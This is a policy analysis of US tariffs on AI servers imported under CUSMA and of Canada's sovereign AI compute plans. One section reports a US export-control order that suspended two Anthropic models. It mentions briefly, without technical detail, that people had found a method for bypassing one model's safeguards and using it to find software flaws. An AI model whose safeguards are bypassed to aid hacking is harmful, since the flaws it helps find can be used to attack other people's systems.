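Holland & Knight's *And the (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026) confirms that goods qualifying under CUSMA are exempt from the latest duty. Servers that don't qualify may also be exempt. The duty largely spares products that were exempt from the previous one, according to *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026) found that product exemptions have kept much of America's AI-related imports free of tariffs.

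Servers qualify easily under CUSMA. Goods made from foreign parts normally have to meet a *rule of origin*, which may require a change of tariff code or a minimum share of North American value. Article 2.10 exempts listed computer equipment, including processing units such as servers, from those rules and treats it as originating in North America whenever it is imported from another member. A server with 5 per cent Mexican content can therefore enter on the same terms as one made entirely in Mexico.

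The share of Mexican computer exports that complied with CUSMA rose from 48 per cent in 2024 to about 85 per cent in 2025. The Rio Times took this as a sign that more production was moving to Mexico, but a simpler explanation is that importers had little reason to claim CUSMA status while every server entered free, and started claiming it when Mexican goods without it faced a 25 per cent tariff.

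### The semiconductor tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. On 14 January 2026 Trump used it to impose a 25 per cent duty on certain AI chips and the products that contain them. The proclamation, published as the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), covers three tariff codes, including the one for servers, but only if the product contains a chip within one of two narrow ranges:

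- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a memory speed between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's H200 falls in the first range and AMD's MI325X in the second. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory is too slow to qualify, and the B200 is too fast. The ranges fit the two chips that BIS had just made easier to sell to China. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as aimed at chips not intended for use in the United States.

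Trump also exempted chips used in American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, guidance from U.S. Customs and Border Protection, limits the data-centre exemption to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A 40-megawatt data centre in Texas that bought a $300,000 H200 server from Juárez would owe $75,000 in duty, unless another exemption applied. CUSMA status would not reduce this duty, because customs officers collect it in addition to any preferential rate under a trade agreement.

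Hsiao says the data-centre exemption let $143.2 billion of processing units into the country almost untaxed. That probably overstates the exemption's effect, since servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are outside the ranges and would owe nothing even without the exemption. To tax those servers, the government would have to widen the ranges as well as end the exemption.

The US administration has been considering a broader tariff. The proclamation set out a second phase with "significant" duties on semiconductors and relief for companies that invest in American production. The administration argues that these duties would reduce a dangerous dependence on foreign chips, because the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was due to report on chips for data centres by 1 July, but nothing had been published by late August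 (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). Around the same time, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* cited press reports that the government might tax servers and drop the data-centre exemption. Lutnick said on 2 September that companies producing in the United States would not pay and that those not building there should expect tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

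CCIA said on 23 October that the exemption was still under review. It estimates that a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6 per cent tax on building data centres, which implies that this equipment makes up about 62 per cent of the cost. It also claims that the tariff would put $900 billion of planned American investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. The first estimate follows fairly directly from the price of the equipment. The second depends on how many projects companies would cancel, and CCIA has an interest in estimating a high number.

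### The 2018 side letters

When the three countries signed CUSMA in November 2018, the United States also exchanged letters with Mexico and Canada about Section 232. It promised to wait at least 60 days before applying a new measure to either country's goods, and to negotiate during that time. Separate letters exempted set quantities of cars and car parts from any Section 232 tariff on vehicles, but no letter gave computers a similar exemption.

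The semiconductor duty took effect for all countries the day after Trump signed the proclamation. If the 60-day promise applied, Mexican and Canadian goods should have been exempt until mid-March, but the proclamation did not delay the duty for them. Little money was at stake, because the duty covers few chips and exempts most American uses.

A tariff on all servers would make the promise much more valuable. At the pace of early 2026, Mexico exports about $20 billion of servers to the United States every 60 days, so a 25 per cent duty would cost importers about $5 billion over that period. But the letters only delay a tariff, and the United States could still impose it if the talks failed.

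### Asian content and Chinese investment

In the CUSMA talks, the U.S. government appears to want stricter rules of origin in several industries, including higher regional value content, according to the Atlantic Council. Greer has sought a rule that half the content of cars exported to the United States be made there.

A 50 per cent North American requirement would be very hard for a server to meet. If Mexico supplies at most 7 per cent of the value, at least 43 per cent would have to come from American or Canadian parts. Chips account for up to 95 per cent of a server rack's content value, according to one estimate in the trade law commentary, so most of those parts would have to be chips. TSMC's factories in Arizona might eventually supply them. The requirement would fit the administration's aim of bringing chip production back to the United States, but Mexican servers would not meet it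 until American factories made enough of the right chips.

Mexico's clearest concessions are on Chinese trade and investment more generally. In December 2023 its finance ministry agreed to cooperate with the US Treasury on screening foreign investment. In December 2025 its Congress approved tariffs of up to 50 per cent on more than 1,400 kinds of goods from countries without a trade agreement with Mexico, including China. The tariffs let Mexico answer complaints that Chinese goods reach the American market through its factories, but they do little to reduce Asian content in servers, because CUSMA requires Mexico to admit the main components duty-free.

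So far, Mexico has also avoided a new round of American tariffs. On 25 November USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies justified action under Section 301. The draft rate for Taiwan is 15 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). None of the rates is in effect, and comments are open until 5 January 2027. USTR also investigated Mexico but has made no finding. El Financiero's *México libra nueva ola de aranceles de Trump* (2026) links the reprieve to a meeting between President Claudia Sheinbaum and Trump in China, and warns that the case remains open. The open case gives Washington another way to press Mexico on Asian content.

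### What a tariff would add to one rack

AI accelerators such as Nvidia's B200 cost about $50,000 each, and the company's largest racks hold 72, according to Tom's Hardware. The rest of the rack, including ordinary processors, networking and cooling, is assumed here to cost $400,000:

72 × $50,000 + $400,000 = $4 million

| Situation | Duty | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| The rack qualifies under CUSMA, as now | 0% | $0 |
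| It loses CUSMA status but is exempt from the Section 301 duty | 0% | $0 |
| It loses CUSMA status and the Section 301 duty applies | 10% | $400,000 |
| The United States taxes all servers under Section 232 at 25 per cent | 25% | $1 million |

The last row assumes that the second phase keeps January's rate and exempts no data centres. Goods charged the Section 232 duty are exempt from the Section 301 duty, so the rack would not be charged 35 per cent. A US withdrawal from CUSMA would by itself produce the outcome in the second or third row, depending on whether servers are on the list of exempt products.

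Mexico adds 3 to 7 per cent of this rack's value, or $120,000 to $280,000, so even the 10 per cent duty would exceed that. Whether companies moved assembly out of Mexico would depend on what the alternatives cost. Taiwanese servers already face a similar 10 per cent duty unless they are exempt, and the draft rate of 15 per cent would add $600,000 if it covered them. A factory in Texas would avoid the tariff on finished servers but might have to pay it on imported boards. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are expanding on both sides of the border, which lets them shift work as the rates change.

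## Canada's AI computing capacity under US controls

The Canadian government is putting billions of dollars into AI, much of it meant to bring more computing power under Canadian ownership. The chips will still come mostly from Nvidia. Canadian-owned companies can buy them without a destination licence, but BIS can change that rule without consulting Ottawa. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also used export controls to cut off two of the most capable AI models for users everywhere, and owning data centres would not have protected Canadians from that order.

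### What Canada has and plans to build

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate cited in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026). That could run about 214,000 H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server. The telecoms company Bell plans a site in Saskatchewan with four times the country's present capacity.

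In its November 2026 budget the government promised to help Canadian AI companies access 500 megawatts of "sovereign AI compute". Instead of paying for all of this itself, it proposes *backstops*, in which it would cover some of the loss if a customer failed to pay, and *offtake agreements*, in which buyers commit to capacity in advance. Sean Mullin, who helped design Canada's earlier computing strategy, told BetaKit that small companies face a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Developers need large customer commitments before lenders will finance a data centre, and they would rather sign a foreign company with a strong credit rating than a Canadian start-up.

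Filling 500 megawatts would take about 357,000 H100s. At US$300,000 per eight-chip server, the servers alone would cost about US$13 billion, so the plan depends heavily on private money. The strategy that Mullin worked on has C$2 billion. The Government of Canada (2025) allocated most of it: up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing power, up to C$700 million for new data centres and up to C$705 million for a Canadian-owned supercomputer for researchers and others.

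One of the first large awards went to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing power at a new data centre in Canada, which the American cloud company CoreWeave runs.

### The ownership test in the Compute Access Fund

The government applied a stricter standard of sovereignty when it changed the terms of its AI Compute Access Fund in November 2026. The fund pays part of the cloud bills of Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees, for projects with computing costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million. A C$700 million top-up in 2026 brought the fund to C$1 billion. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026) reports that it had committed more than C$118 million to 89 companies by 26 November.

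The fund will now pay up to 80 per cent of a company's eligible costs if its computing provider is "sovereign", and up to 50 per cent otherwise. A sovereign provider must be incorporated, owned and operated in Canada, and must make its decisions and store and process data there (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). In the fund's first phase, customers of an American company's Canadian subsidiary received the same two-thirds subsidy as customers of a Canadian-owned provider, as long as the machines and data stayed in Canada.

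The new rates give Canadian-owned providers a large price advantage. A customer pays 20 per cent of a sovereign provider's bill and 50 per cent of anyone else's, so the two cost the customer the same when:

0.20 × Canadian-owned price = 0.50 × foreign-owned price

A Canadian-owned provider could charge two and a half times as much as CoreWeave for the same work without the customer paying more. The government also gets less computing for its money at the higher subsidy rate, where C$1 billion supports C$1.25 billion of cloud bills, compared with C$2 billion at the lower rate.

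A spokesperson for the federal industry department told McIntyre that the definition applies only to this subsidy. The government could therefore use a looser one for its 500-megawatt pledge, and some of that capacity might be housed in American-owned buildings. The Canadian Shield Institute wants similar criteria for federal contracts in general. None of the conditions McIntyre lists concerns where the chips come from.

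### Chips and credit from Nvidia

Nvidia supplies the processors for most AI data centres and often helps finance their construction. It invests in operators, lends to them, promises to buy some of their capacity and guarantees some of their obligations, which encourages others to lend. In *Huang's Nvidia exit puts financing of Canada's AI boom under scrutiny*, McIntyre (2026) reported that some clients in Canadian data-centre deals were already hesitating before Jensen Huang resigned in November. Colette Kress, who briefly replaced him, said the company would be "disciplined and selective" in its financing. Huang has since returned, so it is unclear whether that policy will last.

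If it does, smaller operators will probably be affected most. Meta can pay for a data centre from its own profits, while a young Canadian cloud company may need Nvidia's guarantee to get a loan. The government's proposed backstops could replace some of that support, but the borrower would still spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

Using a Canadian chip designer would not necessarily free Canada from US controls. Tenstorrent, an AI chip company founded in Toronto, has been lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts. But BIS could probably still claim authority over its most powerful chips under the foreign direct product rule.

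### How two AI models disappeared in June

On 12 June 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a limited group.

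An American citizen in Seattle could lawfully have kept using Fable, but a Canadian colleague there on a work visa could not. Anthropic had no quick way to tell its users apart by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government was concerned about a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards and using the model to find software flaws. Anthropic called the method narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said other public models could find the same fairly simple flaws. A senior official disagreed and accused the company of "recklessness" in its response to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

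On 26 June Commerce lifted the requirement on Mythos for certain "trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian working for one of them could therefore regain access to Mythos before a Canadian power company could. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

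### Was using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, as it did when it restricted Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR provision on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

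The second ground doesn't fit the order well. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could interest foreign intelligence services, but the provision concerns particular countries. The letter covered every foreign person, so Canada's favourable place in BIS's country groups made no difference.

A user who types a question into Fable probably does not receive an export either. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user gets only an answer. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services did not treat such use as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best counterargument, which is distillation. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so some of the technology does leak out. But the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a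 program as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation seems similar.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). No court had ruled on the theory when the models came back, though Legion, a California legal software company, had sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. BIS's November rule on rentals regulated the chips instead, which avoided the question of whether remote use is an export.

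The US government has since moved towards checking models before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials completed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models in early August but kept it secret. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* reported that it was still unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Canadian officials could not test a new American model before Canadian banks and hospitals started using it.

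### The response in Canada

Prime Minister Mark Carney responded within two days, while visiting Ireland. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He wanted countries to "build out and diversify". Carney, who ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, likened the shutdown to that crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

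Canada's sovereignty plans began before the June shutdown, which gave a vivid example of the risk they address. Carney launched a C$2.3 billion national AI strategy, including sovereign computing, on 4 June, eight days before the letter. The 500-megawatt pledge and the fund's ownership test came later, and the shutdown may have made both easier to justify.

Canada has also continued to work with American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a Canadian framework for responsible data-centre development, and Anthropic is among the American companies planning multi-billion-dollar projects in the country. Those projects would put more machines in Canada, but Americans would still make the decisions about them.

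### Four kinds of dependence

Canada depends on the United States for AI in at least four ways, and Canadian ownership of a data centre affects them very differently. The term "sovereign compute" can make them look like one problem with one remedy.

| Dependence | What the United States could do | Does Canadian ownership help? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Require licences for new chips | No, and it could make things worse |
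| Cloud ownership | Order an American operator to stop serving a customer | Yes |
| Access to models | Order an American developer to block foreign users | Only for models that run without the developer |
| Legal reach over data | Demand data from an American provider | Usually, if the provider has no significant US business |

Restricting chip supply exerts pressure slowly. If BIS began requiring licences for Canada tomorrow, the H100s already in Quebec would keep working, but their owner would have trouble replacing them, buying spare parts or expanding. Canadian ownership might then be a disadvantage. BIS exempted companies with American parents from the destination licences it introduced in November 2026. If it made the same exemption in Canada, CoreWeave could keep adding chips to its Canadian site while a Canadian-owned competitor waited for a licence.

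**Cloud ownership** matters because an American parent company has to obey US government orders and chooses which customers to serve first when capacity is short. The US government has less power over a Canadian-owned company, but that company still has to follow BIS's rules on the chips themselves, including the rules on Chinese customers.

**Access to models** is where pressure can work fastest. Anthropic's customers lost Fable in one evening, and a Toronto company that used it through Anthropic's service would have lost it even if every other computer it used was Canadian. But a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running it on a Canadian-owned server. A company can also keep using a model from a domestic developer such as Cohere if it or the developer controls enough computers to run it.

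**US legal reach over data** depends on the provider as well as the location of the server. The CLOUD Act covers data that an American provider stores in Montreal. A purely Canadian provider is much less exposed, but one with a large American business might also come under US jurisdiction. Alberta's exclusion of companies subject to the Act protects data more directly than the federal fund's conditions on ownership and data storage.

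### The ownership conditions under CUSMA

An American cloud company might complain that the 80 per cent subsidy breaks CUSMA. The condition that data stay in Canada is fairly easy to defend, because Canada reads the digital chapter as allowing subsidies that depend on where the servers are. The ownership condition goes further, because an American company could keep its servers, staff and customer data in Quebec and its customers would still get only the lower rate.

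CUSMA's chapters on services and investment generally require each country to treat companies from the other two as well as it treats its own. That would normally rule out such a difference, but Article 15.2 excludes subsidies and grants from the services chapter altogether, and Article 14.12 exempts them from the investment chapter's equal-treatment rule. The United States could argue that the money goes to the customer and that its real purpose is to steer private buyers away from American sellers. That describes the effect accurately, but the exceptions cover subsidies that a government provides, regardless of who receives them. They also mention government-supported loans and guarantees, so they would probably protect the backstops in the 500-megawatt plan.

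Canada would therefore have the better case before a CUSMA panel, but it would be more exposed outside the treaty. RBC reports that the US Trade Representative named Canada's sovereign computing initiative as a trade barrier in March 2026, months before the fund adopted its ownership test. Complying with CUSMA would not protect Canada from duties like those of August, which rest on a law against discrimination towards American commerce. A subsidy that openly depends on the owner's nationality would be an easy target for such duties. Washington could also ask Canada to drop the ownership test as part of a new trade deal.

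### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres outside the United States. Such a tax could affect many Canadian projects. Meta has committed C$13 billion to one site in Alberta, and the province hopes to attract C$100 billion of AI data centres in all.

No measure had followed by 25 November, when Riehl (2026) wrote in *Trump doesn't want US data centres built in Canada* that it was unclear how serious Trump was or how he would enforce the tax. Alberta's government said it would wait and see, and keep working with its American partners. Jaxson Khan, a former federal policy adviser, expected the threat to "blow over" once large technology companies had lobbied against it.

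A new tax on American companies would need a vote in Congress, where Trump's party had just lost control in the midterm elections. A tariff would not work well, because customers receive computing power over a network and nothing passes through customs. Export controls would be easier for the administration to use. BIS could require licences for the chips that American companies send to their own foreign data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule's limits on American companies' foreign capacity were a version of this idea.

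Such a measure would hurt Canada's plans to host data centres more than its plans to own them. It might leave more electricity and building capacity for Canadian developers. But the country would lose investment far larger than anything Ottawa has offered, and Canadian companies that rent from American providers would have fewer machines available.

### How much independence does the money buy?

Sceptics can point out that Canadian-owned data centres still depend on American companies. The chips and the best-known models are American, and lenders may want a guarantee from Nvidia. Canadian-owned capacity will also be smaller and probably more expensive than what the largest American cloud companies offer, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, and money spent on it is not available to help businesses adopt AI. Canada's August counter-tariffs add to the cost.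 They cover American networking equipment, cables and cooling systems, according to McLellan's *The trade war raises the stakes for Canada's AI sovereignty* (2026).

The sceptics are right about chip supply, but they give too little weight to how long a cutoff takes to have an effect. The United States can stop an online service within hours. If it stops selling chips, a data centre that already has them can keep running for years, which gives its owner time to look for other suppliers and the Canadian government time to negotiate. That delay is valuable to users who can't tolerate a sudden interruption.

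If a Quebec hospital reads scans with a downloaded model, on chips owned by a Canadian provider with no American business, another order like the one in June would not affect it, and American investigators could not easily demand its records. The hospital would pay more for computing, and its model might be less capable than Anthropic's latest. But if a Toronto start-up's product sends every question to Fable, it would stop working if Washington blocked the model, even if the start-up had moved the rest of its software to a sovereign provider with the fund paying 80 per cent of the bill.
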